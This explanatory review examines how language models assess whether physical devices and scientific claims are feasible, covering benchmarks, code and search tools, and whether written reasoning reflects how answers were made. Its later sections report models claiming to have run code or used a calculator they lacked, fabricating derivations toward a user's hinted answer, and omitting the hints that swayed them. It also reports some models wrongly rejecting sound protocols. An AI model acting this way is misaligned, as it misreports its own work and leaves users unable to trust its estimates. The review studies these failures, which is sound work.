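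Another description is of a radar that detects breathing and heartbeat from small movements of the chest. The filters, reference sensors and statistics are standard. But the equipment list includes a metal plate, and one later sentence puts it between the radar and the person. A 77 GHz wave fades to about a third of its strength within 0.3 micrometres of aluminium. This plate is 5 mm thick, about 17,000 times that, so the radar would detect the plate instead of the person's chest.

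Liu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo v2.5. They used four prompting strategies. The model answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, answered three times with the final answer chosen by vote, or received a report from a program that checks some of the physical constraints.

The labels were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, all counted equally. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the model is right when it uses the label, and what share of the protocols that should get the label do get it. F1 is low if either rate is low. A program that calls every protocol fatal would be right 55% of the time, but its F1 would be 71 for "fatal" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 would be 23.7.

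The best score was 53.0, from DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting. GPT-5.5's highest score was 38.5. Random labels scored 30.5, and a simple count of technical keywords scored 43.0. However, Liu and colleagues tuned that count on the correct labels, which gave it an advantage.

### What the low score means

The best setting scored 53 but missed far fewer than half of the faults. It labeled 79.8% of the fatally flawed protocols fatal, 14.9% minor and 5.3% valid. Much of the low score comes from errors at the boundaries between labels, and the line between minor and fatal faults is partly a matter of judgment.

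Two annotators reviewed the 76 fatal protocols that this setting missed. In 35 cases (46%), the model had mentioned the fault but underrated it, for example by calling an inadequate sampling rate "suboptimal". In the other 41 (54%), it did not mention the fault. The model rated 56 of the 76 protocols as minor, so at least 21 of those ratings must have been for reasons unrelated to the fatal fault. The best setting failed to mention about 11% of all the fatal faults.

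Some fatal faults are not physical. In one protocol, researchers test a blood-pressure sensor on 20 healthy volunteers by putting a catheter into an artery. The catheter would work, but researchers shouldn't do this to healthy people. Rating this fault as minor may be an ethical misjudgment, but it isn't a mistake about physics. Only 33 of the 377 fatal protocols are in the "clinically unsafe" category, though, so leaving them out would not change the overall result much.

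The sampling faults are more worrying, because catching them requires only a textbook rule and a factor of two. The models caught 53% of them on average, while two domain experts caught 98.5%. The metal plate is less typical than it looks, because it belongs to a group of 11 protocols with blocked radio waves, and the models caught 93% of those.

The usefulness of a model's check depends on who would otherwise do it. Of all the fatal faults, the experts caught 96.5%, GPT-5.5 with voting caught 83.8%, and people without relevant training caught 50.9%. Of the sampling faults, GPT-5.5 caught 79% and the untrained group caught 18%.

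GPT-5.5's detection of fatal protocols came with false alarms, and the study's figures for how many are inconsistent. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 16% of the valid protocols. But its overall accuracy of 54.6% amounts to 373 correct labels, and 316 of those were for fatal protocols. It therefore labeled at most 57 of the 232 valid protocols correctly and wrongly flagged at least 75% of them. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting gives at least 46%, compared with 32% in the separate analysis. The two sets of figures can't describe the same answers, so the lower ones are doubtful as estimates of how often these models reject sound experiments.

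The same doubt applies to the effect of the rule-checking report. According to Liu and colleagues, it reduced false alarms on valid protocols from 23% to 14%, averaged over four of the models, although GPT-5.5's rate rose. The average probably did fall, because the accuracy figures also imply that all four models labelled more of the non-fatal protocols correctly with the report.

However, five of the six models caught fewer fatal faults with the report than without it. GPT-5.5 fell from 83% to 75%, for example, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 75% to 65%. The program checks only the constraints it can calculate, and the models may have treated a report with no warnings as ruling out other faults too.

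Agreement between repeated answers was a better guide, though an imperfect one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same label three times for 335 protocols and was right on 80% of those. When its answers differed, the majority label was right only 46% of the time, so disagreement is a good reason to distrust the label.

### Does a complete-looking procedure mislead the models?

Liu and colleagues argue that models take a complete, professional-looking procedure as a sign that the experiment is valid, which they call scaffold bias. Their main evidence is that the gap between experts and models was about 50 percentage points for the six kinds of fault that are hardest to see on the surface, and 24 points for the six most obvious kinds. This is suggestive, but the less obvious faults might be harder for models whatever the surrounding text looks like.

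Missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also told the models that a protocol was fatally flawed and asked which of 12 constraints it violated. With the rule-checking report, Opus 4.7 chose correctly for 73% of the fatal protocols. For about a third of those, it had not called the protocol fatal when judging for itself, but it could identify the violated constraint once told that there was a flaw.

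Another experiment supports the idea of scaffold bias more directly. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, asked models whether scientific claims were feasible, first giving them only the claim and then adding a description of the experiments behind it, without the results. In a set where half the claims were false, the description reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67% to 53%. In a second set, where all the claims were true, the description raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 98% and Gemini's from 87% to 91%.

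The simplest explanation is that a description of a method made these models more likely to answer "feasible", whether or not the claim was true. GPT-5.1's answers hardly changed with the descriptions in either set, so the bias may be fading. None of these results come from the models that did best on the impossible mechanics problems.

### Claims that depend on a measurement

The false claims in the first set come from materials science, where general principles are often not enough to determine whether a claim is feasible. Much of the research on such claims is part of Scientific Feasibility (SciFy), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to automate the assessment of scientific claims.

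SFBench, the set of 197 new claims from Costello and colleagues, came out of the programme's first evaluation. Experts scored each claim from −2 (95% confident that it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident that it is feasible). The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

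The experts also found the task hard. Agreement between each claim's author and a second expert was 0.56 at first. It rose to 0.74 after the authors revised the claims on which the two scores pointed in opposite directions, so the higher figure somewhat overstates how well the experts agreed. The researchers then tested o1, o3 and GPT-5, all now old models, which could use only what they had learned in training. Each newer model agreed better with the experts than the one before, but none matched the experts' agreement with each other.

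The experts found impossible claims much easier to write than feasible ones. For an impossible claim, they could describe an alloy with so much of one element that it would be brittle, then claim that someone had used it for a part that must bend. New claims that were feasible tended to be either obvious or impossible to confirm without an experiment.

Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025), in *MATTER-OF-FACT*, show how much judging feasibility depends on having the experimental results. They used a language model to extract true claims from materials science papers and write a false counterpart for each, for a total of 8,400 claims. The tested models had to judge each claim without the paper it came from, so they in effect had to predict the result. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

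The best accuracy was 72%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached with 20 worked examples. No model exceeded that when it could search earlier papers or run a short simulation. When the models received the source paper, o4-mini reached 96% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got every claim right in a smaller sample. A human expert who had the papers agreed with 93% of the labels at first and 99% after a second look. The stronger models could therefore understand the claims and judge them against evidence, but without the papers they lacked the results.

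Access to the paper did not help every model, as GPT-4o-mini managed only 71% with it.

Models scored 11 to 19 percentage points lower on claims with specific numbers than on qualitative ones in nearly every setting. It is easier to predict that a dopant will raise the temperature at which a material superconducts than to say by how many degrees.

Models with almost the same accuracy can tend toward opposite mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its best setting, scored 72% overall, and o4-mini scored 71% when it could search the literature. Claude wrongly rejected 13% of the true claims and accepted 44% of the false ones, while o4-mini rejected 40% of the true claims and accepted 18% of the false ones.

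More recent models have not done noticeably better. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study of 615 of these claims, GPT-5.1 got 68% right from the claim alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and Grok 4.1 Fast 65%. These models had no worked examples, so the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't exact, but there is no sign of the rapid progress seen on physics problems.

We would expect low scores if many of these claims depend on measurements that nobody can derive. Jansen and colleagues doubt that any method could reach 100%, because the most important results are often surprising. The low scores here are therefore weak evidence that models reason badly about feasibility, but they do show that a model's judgment of such a claim is not much better than an informed guess, even when it comes with a convincing explanation.

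### Research without a ready-made question

The first step of a feasibility check is choosing the limiting quantity. Few of the tests so far require this, but research does. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own projects. An AI agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and must then read the literature, choose a method, run the calculations and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and a second AI model grades the work against the physicists' requirements.

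The agents had tools and up to 10 hours per attempt, but the most successful one, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 46 of 168 attempts (27%). It got all the checked numbers right in 46% of attempts, so it failed many attempts for reasons other than wrong numbers.

Physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts and attributed 48% of them at least partly to a lack of rigour, 34% to a lack of expert intuition, 27% to poor use of the literature and 26% to missed or misunderstood instructions. Errors in the physics itself, such as a wrong formula or missing knowledge of a concept, were less common.

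The typical lapse in rigour was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Similarly, if a model checked a solar-roof estimate by recalculating it from the same mistaken roof area, the two results would agree, but this wouldn't show that the estimate was right.

The examples of missing intuition are closer to judging feasibility. In one task, the agents had to list the sources of error in an experiment with atoms in a highly excited state. They left out the decay of that state, which a specialist would routinely consider. According to the physicists, agents that overlook a main source of error like this generally understand it but don't recognize its importance.

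The pass rate does not measure feasibility judgment. An agent can fail because it overlooked a paper that the task's author considers essential, and the physicists found that the graders had wrongly failed nine attempts. "Expert intuition" is also a loose category, since the task authors decided what an expert would have seen.

Opus 5 made no mistakes on 80 designs when the question named the load or speed to check, while GPT-6 Astra overlooked decisive quantities when it had to find them itself. Someone who suspects what might limit a device can probably get a more accurate answer by naming it in the question.

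## What running code and looking things up add

Tools can do most of a feasibility check, but the model still has to choose the limiting quantity. For the solar roof, a calculator or a short program can do the multiplication, and a search can find the roof area or the efficiency of the latest panels. A simulator helps when no formula gives the answer directly, as with airflow around a new wing.

Suppose a model wrongly decides that charging speed limits a solar car. It writes a program that divides 75 kWh by a charging rate of 11 kW, and Python correctly prints 6.8 hours. The model concludes that a day is long enough to charge the car. The roof supplies far less than 11 kW, but running the program doesn't reveal this.

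| Step of the check | Tool that helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the limiting quantity | None directly | The model checks the wrong limit |
| 2. Recall the facts | Retrieval | The source describes a different case |
| 3. Set up the relation | A simulator or equation solver, if there is no simple formula | The program leaves out something important |
| 4. Do the arithmetic | A calculator or code | The model enters a wrong number |
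| 5. Compare with the claim | Code | The model ignores the result |

A model can run code and still ignore the result. In the mechanics tests, Claude Opus 5 accepted designs that its own program had ruled out.

Search can sometimes help with the first step, because someone may have published an analysis of a similar device. The model still has to recognize that the analysis applies. A program can also test several possible limits at once, but only those the model included.

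### What happens in a tool call

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) treats a tool call as a pause in the model's text while the surrounding software adds the tool's output.

Take the earlier question of whether a heat pump can keep a house warm through a cold week. Suppose the house loses 0.2 kW for every degree between inside and outside, and it takes 5 kWh to warm it by one degree. The pump delivers 5 kW, the house starts at 20 °C, and it is −10 °C outside all week. The model might write this:

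```
T = 20
for hour in range(168):
    T = T + (5 - 0.2 * (T + 10)) / 5
print(round(T, 1))
```

Python runs the loop 168 times and prints 15.0. The model reads that number and can answer that the pump is too weak to hold 20 °C. If the program had crashed, the software would normally have returned the error message, and the model could have corrected the program and tried again.

The program's calculation is correct, but it may not model the house accurately. Many heat pumps deliver less heat in colder weather. If this one delivers only 3.5 kW at −10 °C, the house will cool to 7.5 °C, and running the same program again will not reveal the mistake.

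A model can also write that it ran a calculation when it did not, and only the record of tool calls shows whether the code ran. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) confirmed ten such responses, all from smaller models.

### Writing a program and running it

*PAL* (program-aided language models), by Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), popularized having a model write a program and leave the calculation to Python. They tested this on school word problems with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time.

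About half the numbers in those problems were whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the researchers made a harder version called GSM-Hard. They replaced one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. When Codex worked in words, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. When it wrote programs, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% and 61.5%.)

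Gao and colleagues then compared 25 of the worked solutions with the model's solutions to the original questions. The steps were almost the same in 16 of them, so the larger numbers had mainly caused arithmetic errors. Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes with seven-digit whole numbers, so the smaller fall in the program version must have come from errors in the programs.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the program. Nearly all the benefit of using code therefore came from running it.

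None of the six was a leading model even when the study appeared (they included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the tasks needed many exact steps. Feasibility estimates usually need fewer, but a small model can struggle with those too. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained on the same 1,353 school problems with solutions written either in words or in Python. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy fell from 69% to 11% in words but never dropped below 86% with Python.

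When the model works in words, accuracy falls more steeply than simple error growth would produce. If every operation had the same independent chance of error, accuracy at six operations would have been about 33%. Calculating how far a solar roof can power a car takes four operations, so code is the better choice for a model of this size.

### What fits within a token budget

Lin and Xu give a formal argument for why code extends what a model can do. A program that repeats a step is about the same length whether the step runs ten times or ten million times, while written-out reasoning gets longer with every repetition. So for any token limit, some tasks are large enough that the program fits within the limit but the written-out reasoning does not.

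The heat-pump calculation shows where that limit might matter. Simulating a week hour by hour takes 168 steps, or about 5,000 tokens if a model writes 30 tokens per step. Simulating a 90-day winter minute by minute takes 129,600 steps, or almost 4 million tokens, but a program that does this would be almost the same as the program for the week.

But Lin and Xu's theorem treats two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same algorithm, and a model without code may find the answer with a shorter one. Here, the temperature stops falling when the heat loss equals the pump's 5 kW. Dividing 5 kW by 0.2 kW per degree shows that this happens 25 degrees above the outside temperature, or at 15 °C, so there is no need to run the loop. Many feasibility questions allow shortcuts like this, because a bound is often enough to settle them.

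Another of their proofs uses an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input. A model without access to the box can only guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This describes looking up a measurement better than it describes doing arithmetic, because a model can do arithmetic slowly in writing but can't derive a measurement it never learned.

Lin and Xu also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. For 15.4% of the problems, it found a solution and the text-only model never did. The reverse was true for 1.8%. Its advantage was about 9 percentage points even on the problems least suited to calculation. In some solutions, it used code to test a guess on several cases before looking for a proof. However, the text-only model apparently had not received the same extra training, so Python may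 not account for the whole difference.

### Current models with and without code

Most published comparisons of current models change several things at once. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview was tested with tools on *Humanity's Last Exam*, it had both search and code and could use up to 3 million tokens.

Ran and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using 436 problems from textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. Models either worked out the answer themselves or wrote a Python program that returned it. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. The researchers ran each test three times, with the models' extended reasoning switched on or off.

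| Model | Without code | With code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 95.6% | 97.6% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 90.2% | 91.1% | +0.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning on | 85.5% | 88.5% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 88.1% | 90.8% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 83.1% | 81.7% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning off | 80.3% | 79.4% | −0.9 |

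Code changed scores little on these problems, in some cases by no more than they vary between runs. Extended reasoning helped much more, raising GPT-5.5's score by 7.5 points without code. This is good evidence, at least for textbook calculations, against the sceptical view that models get most of their reliability from tools.

A gain of two points can still matter when the score is already high. GPT-5.5 with reasoning failed about 19 of the 436 problems without code and about 10 with it. The test may also understate how much code can help, because each model wrote one program and never received the output. An ordinary tool call would have returned the output, so the model could have corrected an absurd result.

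Tools seem to help more with longer research problems. In the original CritPt comparison, GPT-5 scored 5.7% without code and nearly twice that with it. Zhu and colleagues also found that it solved 3 of the 70 problems in at least four of five attempts without code, and 6 with code. Newer models with tools now score far higher.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 43 theoretical physics problems. Each problem changes one condition of a published result, and the model has to work out what follows. The models answered once without tools and once with software for symbolic mathematics and retrieval. An answer counted as complete only if every part was right.

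With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 32 complete answers to 34, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 24 to 33, and Qwen3.7-Max from 8 to 17. Kimi K2.6 gained six, while GLM-5.2 dropped from 14 to 13. DeepSeek and Qwen, which improved most, each completed 13 problems they had failed without tools, but failed four they had completed without them.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the incorrect parts of the answers by type of error, using only problems that a model had answered in both settings.

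| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Concept | 70 | 75 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |

With tools, calculation errors fell by almost half, but conceptual errors did not fall. This is to be expected if tools fix the arithmetic but the model still has to choose the right physics. However, the models also had different reasoning budgets in the two settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tools.

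### The right program for the wrong situation

Ran and colleagues tested for conceptual errors more directly by changing one condition in a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer worked. They made 67 of these traps and had nine model configurations answer them with code. The weakest configuration failed 36% of the traps based on problems it could normally solve, and the strongest failed 3%.

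The paper concludes that even frontier models are weak at this kind of judgment, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 3%. But some traps fooled almost all the configurations. In one, the change took the problem outside the range where a standard approximation is valid, and seven of the nine configurations gave the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted.

A problem about air pollution illustrates such mistakes. The task was to calculate how smoke spreads from a source on a completely overcast night, using Turner's published coefficients. Only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5's response described its coefficients as Turner's, but its program used a different set, by Briggs. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the air as stable because it was night. Air is often stable on clear nights, when the ground cools quickly, but thick cloud prevents that cooling.

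These programs ran in Python without errors. A search might have corrected GPT-5.5's mistake, since Turner's coefficients are in a published workbook. DeepSeek's mistake would have been harder to fix that way, because nothing prompted the model to look up something it treated as known.

### Relations without a simple formula

In some physical equations, the unknown appears on both sides. One of Ran and colleagues' problems asks for the diameter of a particle that carries two electric charges and moves through air as easily as a given smaller particle with one charge. The air resistance depends on a correction factor, which depends on the diameter. The usual method is to guess a diameter, calculate the factor, use it to improve the guess, and repeat.

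The right answer is 151.6 nanometres. In one run without code or extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 stopped after the first substitution and gave 178.7, which is 18% too high. With reasoning on, it gave 151.7. Over three runs, five of the six configurations usually solved the problem without code, but only four did with it, even though a program can easily repeat the substitution a hundred times.

Code can also lead a model to use a better physical relation. Another problem is to find how far a layer of air must rise before fog forms. Without code or extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 divided the required cooling by the rate at which rising air cools, and got 0.61 km. It overlooked that the temperature at which fog forms also falls as the air rises. When it wrote a program, it searched numerically for the height at which the air becomes saturated and got the correct 0.76 km in all three runs. A 20% error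 like this would affect a feasibility verdict only if the margin were thin.

Full simulators have helped less than one might hope. *PhysMent* (2026) tested seven leading models that could run experiments in MuJoCo, a program that simulates moving objects. No model got more than 67% of the questions right, across 105 scenes. Allowing more rounds of experiments did not reliably help, and some models got worse. A simulator runs only the experiment the model sets up, so the model still has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

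### Problems with and without web search

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on what search adds for current models. Its test consists of the 50 unpublished research calculations mentioned earlier, on which GPT-6 Astra found errors in the physicists' own solutions. An expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in a day or less. Many are variations on a published calculation. One, for example, requires adapting equations for a five-dimensional black hole to four dimensions and solving them numerically.

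Five AI agents attempted every problem in two settings. They could write and run code on a local machine in both, and could also search the web in one.

| Agent | Solved with search (of 50) | Solved without search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The agents could run code in both settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of search and doesn't show how they would do without code. Astra scored 46 with code available, so calling that a score "without tools" would be wrong.

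The differences are small, and each agent attempted each problem only once per setting. Astra solved three problems only with search and none only without it. If search made no difference, three such results would still all favor the same setting a quarter of the time.

More strikingly, the agents lost little, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from recent papers, which a human would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. If so, retrieval may add little for established theory, though it should still help with new results and the specifications of a particular product.

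In two of its three extra failures without search, Astra rejected solvable problems as impossible. It solved both with search. These problems came from specialized research. In the mechanics tests, which used standard theory, Astra had never rejected a possible problem. When a model without search says that something unfamiliar can't be done, it may not know the method. It helps to ask which law or limit rules the idea out, and to repeat the question with search on.

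GLM did better without search largely because of one group of linked problems, where it made an early sign error in the run with search and carried it through the group. The agents had received some of the key references for these problems in both settings, so search had less to add. A single error like this is weak evidence that search is harmful.

### When the added material misleads

Some errors in TheoPhysEval came from what the agents read. In the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting conditions from a relevant paper although the question specified different ones. It didn't make that mistake when it worked without search.

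Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in CritPt's published example, a problem about detecting errors in a quantum computer. GPT-5 solved it in none of five attempts without tools, four of five with code, and two of five with code and search. Five attempts are too few to show that search caused the drop.

People checking a real device could easily run into the same problem. A model that searches for the efficiency of solar panels may find a record set by a tiny laboratory cell and apply it to a whole car roof. The number would be accurate and well sourced, but the estimate of the roof's power output would be too high.

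Mohammadi and colleagues tested how different kinds of evidence affect feasibility judgments. As described earlier, most of their models did worse on materials-science claims when given descriptions of the experiments. The researchers also gave the models the reported outcomes, with and without the descriptions. The table shows accuracy on the 615 true and false claims.

| Model | Claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
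|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Giving models the outcomes of experiments was clearly safer than giving them descriptions of the experiments, except with GPT-5.1. Describing only some of the experiments was even worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 48% when it saw descriptions of a random half of them. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models were influenced by experiments on the same topic as the claim and rarely checked whether those experiments tested it.

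The paper also reports that outcomes tend to improve on the models' existing knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker. With outcomes, accuracy rose by one to four points for three models and fell slightly for the other two. On the Matthews correlation, a stricter measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, all five models did worse with the outcomes than with the claim alone. Outcomes helped most models on the second set of claims, but those claims were all true, so a bias towards answering "feasible" would have had the same effect.

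Outcomes helped surprisingly little, given that o4-mini reached 96% on claims from the same collection when it could read the source paper. Mohammadi and colleagues gave their models extracted summaries instead, partly so that the models couldn't just match the claim to a sentence in the paper. The summaries may have left out the detail that made a claim false. If a claim depends on an exact temperature or composition, a model probably needs the passage that reports it.

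## Whether written reasoning and stated confidence show how an estimate was made

A language model usually gives an explanation with its estimate, and a confidence level if asked. People who can't check the estimate often rely on these instead. Suppose a model estimates that a solar roof can collect at most 10 kWh on a sunny day, writes out the multiplication, and gives its confidence as 99%. The estimate may be right even if the model didn't get it from that multiplication. The 99% is informative only if about 99 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are right.

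Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Accuracy doesn't guarantee either one. A model could get every estimate right and still give reasoning that doesn't reflect how it produced them. A model that is usually wrong would be well calibrated if its stated confidence were as low as its accuracy.

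### Explanations that differ from the calculation

The clearest cases come from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the researchers could compare the model's text with a partial trace of its network. The model said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had combined a rough total with a memorized last digit. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition from training text describing how people add, whereas it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal computations gave the right totals.

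That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the sum. The researchers also examined steps that the model wrote before answering. In one problem it needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed the network working out the root of 64, as the text implied. In another it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace contained no sign of a calculation. (The tracing method misses part of what a network does, so the researchers could not rule one out.)

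The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a hint that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the model worked backwards from the hint. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. In the square-root problem, a misleading suggestion did not change the result.

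With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755. The invented value is only 6% too high, so it would not make a reader suspicious.

Someone who asks "I worked out that my roof can collect 60 kWh a day, is that right?" gives the model the same kind of target. The model could reach 60 kWh by assuming a roof of 12 square metres, and its arithmetic would be correct. It is safer to ask how much the roof can collect without giving the expected figure.

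### Calculations that never took place

Other models have also claimed work they did not do. In April 2025 Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini. They gave it a program and asked for the result, telling it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written because the answer had to be correct. They found that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks beyond their ability.

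When a model doesn't reason in writing, it can be hard to tell whether such a claim is a mistake, an attempt to please or a deliberate falsehood. Halstead and Westover argue that a reasoning model's written steps often show that the deception is intentional. They suggest the deception may be a side effect of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, but they also list other possible explanations.

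The written steps are therefore worth reading even though they can be unfaithful. If a model writes that it will guess, it very probably guessed, but not writing this is much weaker evidence that it calculated, because the steps in the hinted cosine problem looked normal.

False claims about code have not disappeared, since the ten that Ran and colleagues confirmed date from 2026.

### Whether models disclose what swayed them

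Tracing a network's internal computation takes a lot of work, so most researchers test faithfulness using only the model's inputs and outputs. A common method is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

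In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others gave a supposed answer key. The text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

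The rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method, so these newer models may not be more open than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in their study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. A second way of scoring the same answers, which began with a keyword search, put R1's rate at 94.8%.

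The two scoring methods disagreed most about the professor hints. The keyword method counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, but a judge that looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint counted only 53.9%. Models evidently often mention an expert's opinion and then present their answer as the result of independent reasoning. This type of hint is also the closest to what appears in real feasibility questions, because people promoting an unlikely machine often say an expert has approved it.

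Young also searched the think blocks and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the think blocks referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing their acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

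### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about how much these experiments prove. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning often differs from a model's real decision process and should not count as an explanation of it. The paper surveyed 42 medical AI papers, 16 of which treated such reasoning as a way to make a model interpretable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that leaving out a hint is different from giving false reasons. A network performs many computations at once, and a step-by-step text can't list them all. People's explanations are incomplete too. For example, an engineer's report does not record every conversation that influenced the design.

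The reply is a fair criticism of the percentages, but for an estimate, the omitted influence may be the important one. If a model accepts 60 kWh because the user suggested it and then writes a derivation, the derivation does not show the real reason for the number.

A derivation can be correct without being faithful to how the model made its estimate, so readers can partly protect themselves by checking it. If the roof measures 2 square metres and the formula applies, then 2 × 1,000 × 5 gives the right ceiling however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more for the parts a reader can't check, such as a remembered efficiency or the decision to ignore some effect.

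### Changing the problem to remove a contradiction

A model may also change the question while it works. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this modeling drift. In the paper's main example, a spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then slides down a quarter-circle of radius R to a point O, in a region with an electric field.

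The model wrote that B is higher than A by R, although the rail is horizontal. This mistake led to v² = −gR for the ball's speed at O, which is impossible because the square of a speed can't be negative. The model then set the electric field to zero instead of looking for the mistake. This removed the contradiction, but the model was now solving a different problem.

In the impossible mechanics problems described earlier, models also replaced the given situation with one they could solve. This problem, however, was sound, and only looked impossible because of the model's own error. A contradiction in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a device can't work, unless someone has checked the steps that led to it.

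This kind of drift is easier to catch than the invented cosine because the change appears in the text. The question describes a field, but the model assumes the field is zero. A reader may still miss this by checking only whether each line follows from the one before, and not whether the model's assumptions match the question.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce drift through training. They had models state the objects, constraints and laws before solving each problem, and rewarded them when that description matched the problem. A program also turned the solution into code and tested it, for example by changing an input and checking that the output changed as physics predicts. Scores rose by up to 12.2 points on PhysReason and 5.2 on PHYSICS, two sets of physics problems. These gains don't measure how common drift was, because the training also rewarded consistent calculations and correct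 answers.

Drift may be rarer in leading models than Yang and colleagues imply. They cite failures on CMT-Benchmark as evidence of it, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87% after Ansari and colleagues corrected the benchmark's questions and grading.

### Whether long problems force the steps to matter

Defenders of the computational view reply that when a problem is too long for one forward pass, the model must do some of the computation in its written steps. Unfaithful steps should therefore be most common on easy questions, where the network can find the answer without them. The sum 36 + 59 fits this prediction, as do the experiments in which erasing a model's reasoning ruined its accuracy on competition mathematics.

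Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps determine its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the changed step had not determined it. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

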